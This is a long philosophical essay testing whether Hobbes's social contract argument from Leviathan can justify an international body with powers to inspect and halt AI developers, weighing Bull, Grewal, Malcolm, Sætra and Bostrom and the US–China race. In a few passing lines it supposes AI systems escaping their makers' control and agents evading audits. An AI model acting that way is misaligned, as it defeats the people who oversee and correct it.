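# Hobbes's Social Contract as a Model for International Oversight of AI Developers

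## Hobbes's argument and the proposal modelled on it

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a government strong enough to protect them from one another are at war, whether or not anyone is fighting, and that the only way out is for each of them to hand over the right of self-government to a single authority. The book is a founding text of social contract theory, which justifies political power by an agreement among the people who live under it. Philosophers have mostly read it as a defence of the state, but its reasoning is general enough to try on other cases, and AI is an obvious one. A handful of companies, the *developers*, build the most capable AI models. They compete with one another, as do their governments, and no authority governs them all. Some researchers therefore want an international body with the power to inspect the developers' work and stop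 it. Can the argument that justifies a state also justify such an overseer?

Hobbes wrote most of *Leviathan* in exile in Paris, while King and Parliament fought the English Civil War over who held which powers. He thought the English would never have split into armies if they had not come to believe that King, Lords and Commons shared the sovereign powers. So he defended an authority that holds all the important powers.

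### The argument in *Leviathan*

The steps run from a claim about human bodies to a claim about government.

1. People are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining up with others in the same danger. Nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. And because people have similar abilities they have similar hopes, so that two who want the same thing, and cannot both have it, become enemies.

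2. They fear one another. Hobbes names competition, "diffidence" (his word for distrust) and glory as the causes of quarrel, and distrust does most of the work. If a neighbour may attack, the reasonable precaution is to strike first, and to go on gaining power until nobody else is big enough to be a threat. Many people would happily live "within modest bounds", he grants. But some enjoy conquest for its own sake, and with such people about, the modest cannot survive for long on defence alone.

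3. Without a common power, they are therefore in a condition of war. A *common power* is an authority set over all the parties, with enough right and force to make them keep their agreements. The *condition of war*, which later writers usually call the state of nature, is life without one. War here means a standing readiness to fight. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a matter of many days' inclination to rain and not of a shower or two. Nobody plants or builds when someone else may take the harvest, and life is, in his famous phrase, "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

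4. In that condition everyone has a right to everything. The *right of nature* is each person's liberty to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. Since each person is the only judge of what that takes, the right has no outer limit and extends even to other people's bodies. Nobody is safe while everybody keeps it.

5. Reason tells them to lay this right down, on one condition. People should seek peace wherever they have some hope of getting it. From this Hobbes derives a second rule, that a person should be willing to give up the right to all things "when others are so too", and be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others in return. Someone who gives it up alone merely becomes prey, and nobody has a duty to do that.

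6. Promises cannot meet the condition. A *covenant* is a contract in which at least one side performs later and the other must trust them until then. In the condition of war whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, so any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. Words are too weak, Hobbes thinks, to hold back ambition and greed. People need a power that can threaten a punishment greater than whatever they would gain by cheating.

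7. So they create a sovereign. Each person covenants with every other, in words such as "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself", and names the same man or assembly, on condition that the rest do likewise. *Authorisation* means agreeing in advance to count another's acts as one's own. The *sovereign* is the person or assembly that holds the common power and whose acts the subjects own in this way. Hobbes insists that this is more than people being of one mind, because a like-minded crowd soon disagrees about how to use its strength, and allies who unite for one battle fall out after it. Founding by agreement he calls *institution*. He also allows a second route, *acquisition*, in which people submit to a stronger party who could otherwise destroy them.

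8. Peace follows. The sovereign now commands the combined strength of the subjects, and fear of that strength keeps them off one another. It also makes promising safe, since whoever performs first can count on the sovereign to make the other side perform too.

Hobbes argues that without a common power, frightened people with ordinary sense will end up in a condition of war. He does not present this as history, and he admits that the condition never held over the whole world at once. His evidence is what happens when a peaceful country falls into civil war, and what people do even under good laws, such as locking their doors at night and their chests from their own servants. Because the claim is conditional, the argument can be applied to AI without showing that developers or states ever signed anything. It depends on people lacking assurance about what others will do, not on their being wicked,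 so a person could accept all eight steps while thinking rather well of most of humanity.

### What developers and states would hand over

In the AI case, developers would give up the final say over their own development work. An *oversight body* would be an international organisation with authority to inspect, limit or halt AI development. This authority would consist of four powers.

The mildest power is to require reports. A developer would have to tell the body which models it is training, how much computing power it is using, and what the finished models can do. The next is inspection, because a report is only as reliable as the developer that files it. The body's staff could enter data centres, look at training records and run their own tests. Checking that a party is keeping an agreement, by inspection or by technical means, is called *verification*. The body could also limit training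 by capping the computing power that goes into a single model or by banning certain lines of research. Finally, it could order a developer to stop a training run or withdraw a model, even if the developer's own engineers were sure that the model was safe.

The halt order most resembles what Hobbes had in mind. A developer can report and admit inspectors while still deciding for itself what to build. Under a halt order, it has to replace its own judgement with the oversight body's. Hobbes says subjects do the same when they submit both their wills and their judgements to the sovereign.

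People have proposed bodies of roughly this kind. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called for one that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict research. The talk was based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. Scher considered sanctions against violators and even the destruction of infrastructure, and he conceded that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous work from harmless work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out the plan as a draft treaty. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes an older proposal, from 2021, for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which states would share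 the benefits of AI and in exchange promise not to turn it into a weapon. Both proposals start from arms control, since Scher's precedents are past weapons agreements and the case for the 2021 agency rests on the nuclear bargain, with no appeal to Hobbes.

As of December 2026, no international body holds these four powers over developers. Chatham House, a London policy institute, found this year that most international institutions lack the means to constrain either the states or the companies that lead in AI. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment US executives signed at the White House on 29 September provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The European Union comes closest with its AI Act, but the law reaches foreign developers only through the European market.

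### The analogy, part by part

Lining up the two cases gives something like this.

| In *Leviathan* | In the AI case |
| --- | --- |
| Individuals with no government | Developers, or the states they work in |
| Rough equality: the weakest can kill the strongest | No one far enough ahead to feel safe |
| Distrust, which makes striking first reasonable | Fear that a rival will reach a decisive capability first |
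| Condition of war | A race with no authority over the racers |
| Right of nature | Freedom to build whatever one judges necessary |
| Covenant | An agreement to pause, or to cap training |
| Sovereign | Oversight body |
| The sovereign's sword | Sanctions, control over chips, the ability to shut a data centre |
| Safety of life | Safety from rivals, or from a catastrophe caused by AI |

The top and bottom rows each contain an "or", and a good deal hangs on both.

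Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers. These are different problems because companies already live under a sovereign that can pass laws to regulate them. If companies take the place of Hobbes's individuals, the argument may show only that their own governments should regulate them. It would then be up to the US government to address one American firm's fear of another. A case for an *international* overseer has to treat states as the individuals, either directly or as the powers behind the companies. That requires what scholars of international law call the *domestic analogy*, the inference from what individuals need for order to what states need for order. Hobbes goes part of the way by comparing kings to gladiators, but he never asks kings to accept a common power.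 Grewal (2016), in the *Yale Law Journal*, discusses this under the heading of "the refusal of a global Leviathan".

In *Leviathan* the danger comes from other people, so a person alone on an island has nobody to fear. Some of the danger in AI is similar. Chatham House describes a competition in which each superpower sees victory as a decisive national advantage and defeat as a threat to its existence. But an AI catastrophe could also start as an accident, with a system that its own makers failed to control, and a developer with no rivals would still run that risk. Hobbes gives parties a reason to submit to an overseer for protection against other people's hostility, but not for protection against everyone's mistakes, including their own.

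Hobbes's right of nature also applies only loosely to AI developers, because he grounds it in self-preservation. A state could plausibly claim that falling behind threatens its survival, but a company that falls behind loses money.

### Who has applied Hobbes to AI

Many writers on AI cite Hobbes, but hardly any use him as a model for international oversight of developers. The fullest treatment, *AI and the Social Contract* by Chung and Schiff (2025) of Purdue University, compares five theorists: Hobbes, John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. For each theorist, Chung and Schiff work out what makes authority legitimate (proper procedure, moral substance, or acceptance by the people subject to it) and what counts as consent (an explicit act, a tacit one, or what reasonable people would agree to under impartial conditions). They find that government use of AI falls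 short on all five theories. Their typical case is a person subject to an algorithm's decision, such as an immigrant whom a screening tool turns away because of a risk model that the applicant cannot see or contest.

They are fairly hard on Hobbes. They read him as judging authority by whether it keeps order, so that a government could defend AI policing tools on crime figures alone, even if the tools burdened particular communities. They do take from him a demand for clear responsibility, under which every AI system in public governance should have a named authority that is legally accountable for it. This is an odd thing to take from *Leviathan*. Hobbes wants no doubt about who decides, but he also holds that subjects authorize whatever the sovereign does and so can never accuse the sovereign of injustice, which is close to the opposite of accountability.

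Chung and Schiff touch on the international question in a table of dilemmas, where they describe Hobbes's framework as bounded by territorial jurisdiction. That is not obvious, because his definition of a commonwealth mentions a multitude and its covenants but no territory. To deal with AI's global reach, they propose a "polycentric" scheme with authority at several levels, combining local participation from Rousseau, national accountability from Locke and transnational ethics councils from Rawls. Theirs is the one systematic comparison of contract theories for AI, and its proposal for international oversight takes nothing from Hobbes.

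Most other work applies Hobbes to domestic government. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond reads Hobbes's argument as one about negative externalities, the costs that people's actions impose on others. The more a technology empowers individuals, the more they can hurt one another, and the result is either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. This reading would extend naturally to states, since an AI accident in one country may do damage in another, but Hammond does not extend it and seems content with anarchy among states. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that artificial general intelligence could produce a "despotic Leviathan", in which the state watches everyone, or an "absent" one, which loses its standing to private actors. *Leviathan meets the singularity* (Weiss and Lindop, 2025) uses Leviathan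 to discuss Big Tech's growing role inside government. *Sovereign AI* (2025) applies Hobbes only in a remark that his indivisible authority could mean a state-controlled AI system.

Computer scientists have cast the AI systems themselves as Hobbes's individuals. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) matches six propositions from his philosophy, among them determinism, self-preservation and equality of condition, to programs that learn by trial and reward, with the aim of getting such programs to cooperate. *AgentCity* (2026) is a design for governing economies of autonomous agents by smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. An agent that breaks its terms is automatically penalised, which the paper calls "the sword without the sovereign". This weakens the case for a Hobbesian overseer, since it suggests that enforcement might not need a ruler. But the arrangement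 works inside a system where code controls everything of value, and code does not control data centres and armies in that way. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) credits a looser borrowing to Pierucci and colleagues, who call a world of agents that evade their audits a "kingdom of darkness". In *Leviathan* that phrase is the title of the fourth part, which deals with misread scripture, demonology and bad philosophy.

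Two pieces come closer to the proposal. Croucher's *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI*, a *Newsweek* article of November 2026, applies the condition of war to AI-driven cyberattacks, in which attackers work beyond the reach of their victims' governments and no "common sheriff" can pursue them. Croucher considers a global Leviathan but rejects it, arguing that an authority able to identify every user would be a perfect surveillance state. He prefers enforceable rules among states that share democratic safeguards. His subject is online crime and security, however, not the companies that train the models. You On AI's *Thomas Hobbes vs Andy Clark on AI* draws the exact analogy, in which labs and states race without a referee and a single sovereign is the cure. But it is an undated, imaginary debate in which a fictional Hobbes recites the case, and it carries no weight as scholarship.

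Writers on AI mention the analogy with Hobbes more often than they develop it, and the people who design international overseers base their arguments on nuclear treaties instead.

### The claims the analogy needs

Anyone who wanted to make the argument in earnest would have to establish seven things.

1. States stand to one another as individuals do without a government. They must be near enough in strength, and insecure enough, for subjection to look like a good trade. If they can live tolerably well without a common power, the overseer is a cure for an illness they do not have.

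2. Promises of restraint fail when nobody enforces them. An agreement between independent parties with no power above them is a *league*. If developers or states can keep one, the reasoning breaks off at step 6 and no sovereign is necessary.

3. A company can be a party to the contract. Hobbes starts from people, who have lives to lose and owe nothing yet to any government, and a developer is not in that position.

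4. The parties could hand over control of AI alone and still get the benefit. Hobbes thought that the powers of a sovereign come as a set, and that a ruler who gives one away soon finds the others useless. An oversight body with a limited mandate has to be an exception to this, or else the analogy proves far more than its users want.

5. Some route leads from here to there, whether institution or acquisition.

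6. The body could compel a party that refuses. A Hobbesian sovereign can, because it has what later theorists call a *monopoly on force*: it is the only body in the territory entitled and able to coerce. An oversight body would face states that still have their armies.

7. The parties would get what they submitted for. People obey a sovereign in return for protection, so an overseer that left them as exposed as before, to their rivals or to a runaway system, would have no claim on their obedience.

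## Whether states are in the position of Hobbes's individuals

Companies already have governments above them, so the case for an international overseer rests on the insecurity of states. Its supporters need to show that states with no authority over them are about as badly off as people with no government. Hobbes discusses both cases in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* and treats them differently.

### Why people need a common power

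Hobbes counts people as equals because even the weakest can kill the strongest. This vulnerability gives the strong a motive to join the contract, since a person nobody could hurt would have no reason to give anything up for protection.

Hobbes thinks people are even closer to equal in mind than in body. Prudence comes from experience, and equal time gives people equal experience of the things they apply themselves to. He also argues, half-jokingly, that almost everyone thinks they are wiser than most people, and that there is no surer sign of an equal distribution than everyone being content with their share. But he leaves science, the skill of reasoning by general rules, out of the comparison. Very few people have it, he says, and those few have it "but in few things", because nobody is born with it or picks it up while attending to something else. A lead in building AI is a lead in science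 in this sense, so his case for natural equality does not cover it.

Hobbes's three causes of quarrel are competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes people fight for gain, to become masters of other people's persons, wives, children and cattle. Diffidence makes them fight for safety, to defend what they have. Glory makes them fight for reputation, over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion. All three have obvious counterparts in AI, since governments want the income it brings, fear a rival's weapons and care about national prestige.

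Diffidence gives even people who want nothing from their neighbours a reason to attack them. Someone who plants a field has to expect others to come with "forces united" and take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life. Whoever takes it then faces the same danger from others. Hobbes thinks people in this condition ought to be allowed to strike first.

For Hobbes, a known readiness to fight counts as war as long as "there is no assurance to the contrary", and all other time is peace. A common power brings peace by supplying that assurance, even if the people under it dislike one another as much as before. Two companies racing to release the better model are not at war in this sense, however little they trust each other, because neither is preparing to use violence. Two governments with nuclear weapons are much closer to Hobbes's state of war.

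### Kings as gladiators

Besides civil war, Hobbes gives two examples of the condition of war. The first is some peoples in America, who he believes have no government beyond small families. The second is kings. Even if individuals had never lived in a condition of war, he says, sovereigns always have. Because they are independent, they live "in continual jealousies, and in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. By this he means forts, garrisons and guns on the frontiers, and spies in the neighbouring kingdoms.

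In *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Grewal calls relations between states Hobbes's only sure example of the state of nature. He also reports the historian Richard Tuck's suggestion that early modern philosophers began with the anarchy they could see among princes and then imagined individuals living the same way. If that is right, thinkers who reason from individuals to states are reversing the order in which the idea developed.

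Hobbes limits the comparison in the next sentence of *Leviathan*. Because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", he says, their posture of war does not lead to "that misery which accompanies the liberty of particular men". The garrisons that alarm a kingdom's neighbours also protect its own farmers and merchants. Earlier in the chapter, he says people without a government lack agriculture, navigation, large buildings, arts and letters, but a kingdom with guns on its frontier can have all of these. So although kings are in a condition of war, they lack the main reason he has given for wanting to leave one.

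Hobbes never proposes a sovereign over sovereigns. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Bull (1981) says the idea does not seem to have occurred to Hobbes. Grewal finds this hard to believe, because any educated European of the time knew about the Roman Empire and knew that some late emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole earth. Bull's own evidence supports Grewal's doubt, since Bull notes how savagely Hobbes attacked the papacy's surviving claims to universal rule. Since Hobbes argued at length against one claimant to world rule, he had presumably thought about world rulers, so the omission looks deliberate.

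Scholars who think Hobbes regarded war between nations as permanent often quote a late work, his dialogue between a philosopher and a student of English law. The lawyer says that one nation can never count on lasting peace with another, since nobody on earth is strong enough to punish either for doing wrong. Grewal objects that the line belongs to the lawyer, whose opinions the dialogue is meant to undermine, and that Hobbes held the work back from publication and seems not to have finished it. Even taken at face value, the line explains why nations stay hostile without recommending that they set up a common power.

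### The domestic analogy, premise by premise

According to Grewal, Bull brought the phrase "domestic analogy" into general academic use. As an argument for a world-level authority, the analogy has the following steps.

1. People with no common power over them are in a condition of war.
2. Their situation puts them there: they can destroy one another, and nobody can give anybody else assurance.
3. States have no common power over them either. They too can destroy one another and cannot give assurance.
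4. So states are in a condition of war with one another.
5. This condition is so bad that the parties would do better to submit to a common power than to remain in it.
6. A common power over states would end their condition of war, as a government ends it among individuals.
7. So states ought to submit to one.

Hobbes says that states are in a condition of war, but he denies that their condition is as miserable as that of individuals, and he does not discuss whether a power set over states would work. Anyone who cites him in support of a world-level authority has to argue separately that states' condition is as miserable and that such an authority would remedy it.

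Distrust among sovereigns does not explain Hobbes's silence about a contract among states. Grewal quotes the political theorist Michael Williams, who points out that individuals in the state of nature distrust one another just as much, so if distrust ruled out a contract among states, it would also rule out the original contract. The explanation has to be some difference between states and people, or some other remedy that Hobbes had in mind.

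### How states differ from people

Bull argues that states differ from Hobbes's individuals in being less vulnerable. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza had already remarked that a person has to sleep every night, often falls ill and finally grows old, while a commonwealth can keep up defences that do not depend on any one member. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, added that war never consists of a single instantaneous blow, and that the loser may be able to reverse a defeat later. Unlike a murdered person, a conquered country often has a second chance, as Poland had.

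States are also unequally vulnerable. Great powers are safer than small ones, islands have often been safer than countries with land borders, and between the world wars people compared Canada to a fireproof house, while Belgium and Holland were exposed to attack. Bull thinks anarchy among individuals is intolerable because they are equally vulnerable. Strong states can protect themselves and have little to gain from submitting, and the order that has grown up among states reflects this.

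Drawing on the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius and his followers, Bull also argues that states can form a society without a government. States in this society fight wars, but law and custom regulate them, and states also trade, exchange ambassadors, keep a balance of power and set up international organisations. They do this partly from prudence and partly because they have a stake in keeping the system going. Bull still thinks Hobbes is partly right, because states hold nearly all the armed force in the world and in a crisis behave much as Hobbes described. But he claims that states can reasonably prefer an anarchic and dangerous condition to a world government.

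He gives an example that carries over to AI quite well. If all states agreed to disarm completely, they would still want enough force to keep order at home, and those police forces would immediately affect relations between them. Few people would give up internal security to remove that danger. Governments that agreed to stop building AI for use against one another would likewise want to keep AI for policing, tax collection and defending their own networks, and their neighbours would have to wonder what else it could do.

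Noel Malcolm, a leading Hobbes scholar, thinks critics have misused these differences. In *What Hobbes Really Said*, published in The National Interest, he sets out the standard textbook refutation of Hobbes on international relations. According to that refutation, states are not equal, so the premise of equality fails. States also do not die as people do, since a country can survive terrible destruction, or vanish peacefully when its citizens vote to merge with another. And if the parallel held, Hobbes would have had to call for a world state, which he never did.

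Malcolm replies that Hobbes never meant the parallel to be strict, so showing where it fails does not refute him. He adds that weak states can defeat strong ones by forming alliances, which is one of the ways Hobbes's weak individuals kill strong ones. More importantly, Hobbes uses equality to explain why the state of nature becomes a constant threat to everyone's life. Once people have a government, that threat falls, and they have much less reason to threaten the lives of foreigners.

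On this reading, the legal position does carry over. Before there is a state, people owe one another no enforceable duties. Once there is one, they owe such duties to their fellow citizens but still owe none to outsiders, with whom the sovereign now deals on their behalf. Sovereigns remain subject to the laws of nature, including the rules that they allow trade and give mediators safe conduct, but they may set these rules aside when survival requires it.

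Malcolm notes a further difference that weakens the case for an AI overseer. Individuals in the state of nature must put survival first, but a sovereign has a wider job, because Hobbes says that the safety of the people includes "all other contentments of life" as well as bare preservation. A government deciding whether to halt AI development may therefore weigh new medicines and economic growth against the danger. Hobbes's individuals could not make such trade-offs, and the contract was so easy to recommend partly because they put survival first.

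This reading defends Hobbes against the textbook account, but if the parallel between individuals and states is loose, supporters of an overseer need a new argument to extend his conclusion to states.

Grewal goes further and says that Hobbes's remedy for war between people, a "well-ordered commonwealth" founded by agreement among equals, was also his remedy for war between states. Hobbes claimed to show the "royal road to peace", and Grewal takes this promise to cover foreign wars as well as civil ones. He reconstructs the mechanism from several of Hobbes's books. Passions such as glory come from comparing one's own power with other people's. A sovereign makes subjects roughly equal in power under the law, so these passions fade and the state becomes less inclined to conquest. Hobbes also compared military adventure to gambling, which leaves most people poorer. Fear is also less likely to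 cause war between states, because a state can build forts and employ spies and so has less need than an individual to strike first. On this account, a world of such states would not need a global sovereign.

Grewal calls this reconstruction speculative, since Hobbes never describes a world made up of such commonwealths. It deals well with wars of glory but is less convincing about fear, which Hobbes says makes even modest people attack. On fear, Grewal has to rely on Bull's observation that states are hard to destroy, and add that they can usually find out what their neighbours are planning. An AI race could undermine both points. A foreign spy can count missile silos from a photograph, but would have a harder time telling what a model can do, or how close a laboratory is to a better one. And the two governments that matter most in AI already keep order at home, but this has not calmed them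 much.

Bull, Malcolm and Grewal disagree about much, but all rely on the fact that a functioning state keeps its people reasonably safe from other states. If that stopped being true, none of their explanations would be enough.

### Weapons that reach every subject

Hobbes exempts sovereigns from the misery of the state of nature because they protect their subjects' industry, so the exemption could lapse if that protection failed. If a weapon could kill the subjects however well their sovereign guarded the frontier, they would be in much the same position as the farmer waiting for armed strangers. Hobbes also holds that people owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, so these subjects would have grounds to look for a better protector.

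People first made this argument about nuclear weapons, and Bull states it fairly. A nuclear war could be the single instantaneous blow that Clausewitz thought impossible, and it could destroy a whole people, leaving nobody to reverse the defeat. If enough countries acquired the weapons, they might also make states equal, as the dagger makes individuals equal. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known American realist of the period, came to support a global state because of the nuclear danger, and Grewal lists several later thinkers who did the same. Grewal regards Morgenthau's change of mind as a natural development of a simplified reading of Hobbes, in which the world is only anarchy and there is only one cure for it.

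Bull was not persuaded, because nuclear weapons had spread slowly and had left the inequalities between states in place. States had also not moved towards a world contract, whether or not they should have. Many people thought the weapons made anarchy safer, because each side feared retaliation. Fear of death, which drives Hobbes's individuals into the commonwealth, had instead kept the nuclear powers in what Hobbes calls the "posture of gladiators", armed and watching each other.

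The historical point is true, but it only partly answers the argument. Hobbes is telling people what it would be reasonable to do, and states may have been unreasonable or lucky. Deterrence also held for a technical reason that may not apply to other weapons. Bostrom recalls in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that American war plans leaned towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis until both superpowers had forces that could survive a first attack, as they did by the mid-1960s. Much of that protection came from submarines that nobody could find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through almost unharmed, or at least believed that it would. Each side would then have had Hobbes's reason for anticipation in its purest form, and at the peak they had up to 70,000 warheads between them.

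*A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument based on Hobbes. Sætra starts from Hobbes's view that only individuals matter, and does not try to prove that states resemble people. Individuals set up a commonwealth for their own safety, and it has no value beyond that. The borders of existing states are an accident of history. Any political arrangement should therefore be judged by whether it gives individuals peace, and people should want a world government if it would do so better than a system of states. On this view, the present system may be a late stage of the state of nature.

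Sætra also answers the objections about vulnerability, which he takes from the political theorist Charles Beitz. He argues that nuclear weapons can end a state suddenly, that digital technology lets foreign powers undermine one quietly, and that in any case a state's decisions are made by individuals, who can be assassinated as easily as anybody else. The last point is ingenious but weak, because leaders can hire bodyguards to protect themselves without a world government.

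Sætra softens the state of nature to bring it closer to international life, and this causes more trouble. He reads Hobbes's list of missing arts as a rhetorical device and points out that Hobbes allows for families, alliances and some valid contracts before there is any government. This is good scholarship, but a milder state of nature gives people less reason to leave it. Sætra answers that a short and brutal life is reason enough. That is true, but most people under today's states do not live such lives, which was Hobbes's point in exempting states.

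His two cases are the war in Ukraine, which was a few months old when he wrote, and the environmental crisis. The war fits Hobbes well, at least for Ukrainians, but climate change fits badly because nobody is attacking anybody and the harm comes from many people going about their business. AI is not among his cases. He acknowledges that a covenant among states is unlikely in the near future, that conquest would probably make the dangers worse, and that a single state might be too large to be stable. He does not consider that a world government could itself fall into civil war, the evil Hobbes feared most, and that there would then be no foreign country to escape to. He concludes that people should study possible routes to a world government and take one if it opens up, which is a weaker conclusion than the article's title suggests.

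Unlike Sætra, Bostrom explains when states would fail to keep their people safe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, from which humanity has drawn many white balls and some grey ones. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn also holds a black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible acts, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake, and people have the usual mixture of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half lasting over a decade.

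Bostrom distinguishes several ways this could happen, two of which concern deliberate violence. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some of the few people who want to destroy a city would do it. This is close to Hobbes's original problem, except that the weakest have a deadlier weapon, and Bostrom's remedy is extreme policing. In the "safe first strike" case, the danger comes from states, because a new weapon rewards whoever uses it first. He mentions artificial intelligence once here, in a list of possible examples that also includes biological weapons and swarms of killer drones. An authority that could forbid every state to use the weapon would help in this case, but policing would not.

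Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that a bad faction could take control of a world authority, with nothing outside it to correct the problem. But he has a good reply to anyone who would wait until the danger is obvious. The superpowers lived for decades under a threat they both acknowledged and still did not get rid of their nuclear weapons, and a new technology might leave much less time.

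### What advanced AI would have to be like

Even if the argument from catastrophic weapons is sound, it applies to AI only if several separate claims about the technology are true.

AI would put states in the position of Hobbes's individuals only if it threatened people's lives. If a state loses a market, or even its influence over the rest of the world, its subjects can still carry on their work. A rival's system would threaten lives if it could find the submarines on which deterrence depends, make a plague easy to design, or escape its owner's control and do great damage.

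To be in the position of Hobbes's individuals, states would also have to be unable to protect their people on their own. If AI systems that find weak points in a power grid are equally good at repairing them, AI adds to a state's defences as forts do, and states can still protect their people. If attack has a lasting advantage, Hobbes's reason for exempting states from the need for a sovereign starts to fail. Nobody yet knows whether attack will have that advantage, and the answer may differ between, say, cyberattack and biological weapons.

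Deterrence would have to fail too, since nuclear weapons already threaten every subject's life and states have chosen to live with them. Deliberate attacks with AI might be deterred in the same way, because the attacker has cities to lose. Accidents cannot be deterred, and threats would have little effect on a runaway system that has no territory. Hobbes's contract suits AI better here than one might expect. Bull observes that people form commonwealths partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and that mankind as a whole has never had an outsider to unite against. An AI system that no government controlled would be the first plausible one. But governments would have to believe in such a system before it appeared, which would be hard.

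Finally, the danger would have to come from the lack of a common power. Bostrom gives one example where it does and one where it does not. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The physicists would have wanted to wait, but they might well have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. An authority over both countries could have made both wait. In his other example, a physics experiment destroys the planet through an effect that everybody had good reason to think impossible. Even perfectly coordinated scientists around the world would have approved the experiment, and so would an overseer. Hobbes's argument can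 help when a developer's engineers see a risk but continue because of a rival, as the bomb physicists might have done, but not when nobody suspects the danger.

No AI system has yet done harm on the scale that Bostrom defines, so Hobbes's exemption still covers the states that are building AI. Their people's industry is intact, and a good part of it now consists of building AI. Whether that will last can only be forecast. Hobbes counts a known readiness to fight as war, so he would not require anyone to wait for the first battle. But he does require the condition to be miserable before he tells people to leave it, and "continual fear, and danger of violent death" does not yet describe most people's experience of AI.

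### The United States and China

If any states are in the position of Hobbes's individuals with respect to AI, they are the United States and China, which have the leading developers. Their resources are unequal, since American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, and the US government restricts exports of the most advanced chips to keep it that way. The gap in what the models can do is much smaller, with the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones.

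Neither measure settles whether the two countries are equal in Hobbes's sense, which is that the weaker can kill the stronger. China can, because it has nuclear weapons. This equality would hold even if China had no AI developers, and so far it has supported deterrence instead of a contract. The weaker side can also use the methods Hobbes lists for individuals. It can look for allies or use "secret machination", which today would mean stealing a model or sabotaging a data centre.

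The AI gap matters if the leading country could use it to make itself safe from the other's weapons. If a few months' lead is never enough for that, the two countries stay roughly equal and can remain armed and wary. If it is enough, the equality ends when the leader succeeds. The leader then needs no protection and has no motive to submit to anyone, while the other country can only give in. Before that happens, the other country has every reason to strike. Hobbes's argument for a sovereign by agreement applies when each side thinks a decisive lead is possible and neither is confident of getting it.

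That may be a fair description of the present, given how little either government can know about the other's laboratories. But the same uncertainty can also keep them from reaching an agreement. In Hobbes, equal ability produces equal hope, and people who hope to win go on competing. He jokes that people see their own wisdom close at hand and other people's at a distance, and the same applies to governments. A country that is ahead in computing power can easily believe it will stay ahead, and one only months behind can easily believe it will catch up.

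Most other states have neither a leading developer nor nuclear weapons, so Bull's point about unequal vulnerability applies fully to them. Hobbes's argument relies on an equal power to do harm. The strong man submits because the weak man can kill him in his sleep. A supporter of the overseer could reply that an uncontrolled system would kill Icelanders as readily as Americans, but this equal exposure would not give Iceland the means to cause a comparable accident. The United States therefore has no reason to fear Iceland and, on Hobbes's reasoning, nothing to gain by accepting a common master with it.

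## Promises of restraint that nobody enforces

Two governments that could agree to hold back on AI and keep the agreement would not need a common power, even if they were as exposed to each other as Hobbes's individuals. Governments keep many agreements that no higher authority enforces. The case for an oversight body therefore depends on Hobbes being right that promises are worth little in the condition of war. His argument in chapters 14 and 15 of *Leviathan* is more qualified than his best-known line on the subject, "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

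### Going first

If the United States and China agreed to stop their largest training runs, the Americans in January and the Chinese in June, the Americans would go five months without theirs in return for a promise. Hobbes holds that such a covenant, with no power over the parties, becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion". Whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", which no covenant can oblige people to do because they can never give up the right to defend their own lives. He adds that in the condition of war people are the judges of their own fears. Each government would therefore decide for itself whether its suspicion was reasonable, and one that wanted to leave the agreement would probably find a reason to.

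Hobbes also says that the fear that cancels a covenant must come from something that happened after the parties made it, such as "some new fact or other sign of the will not to perform". Anything that did not stop them from promising cannot excuse them from performing. If Washington signs an agreement knowing that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI, it cannot later cite that ambition as a reason to leave. It would need a new development, such as the discovery of a large undeclared data centre. For Hobbes, even a weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it until a new and just cause of fear arises. So agreements between sovereigns can bind in *Leviathan* while no such cause exists. Inspectors would therefore be useful even if they could not punish anyone, because they could establish whether there was one.

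Hobbes thinks people can be made to keep their word only by fear of what will happen if they break it or by pride in not needing to break it. He thinks such pride is too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure, as most chief executives and heads of government do. People with no government over them can only ask one another to swear by the God they fear, and he thinks an oath adds nothing to the obligation.

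Hobbes does not excuse bad faith, even where nobody enforces promises. He holds that the laws of nature, the rules reason gives people for keeping the peace, always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so everyone must want peace and make an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" towards it. They do not always bind *in foro externo*, or in action, because nobody has to become prey by keeping promises when others don't. But people who break the rules despite having enough security that others will keep them are seeking war.

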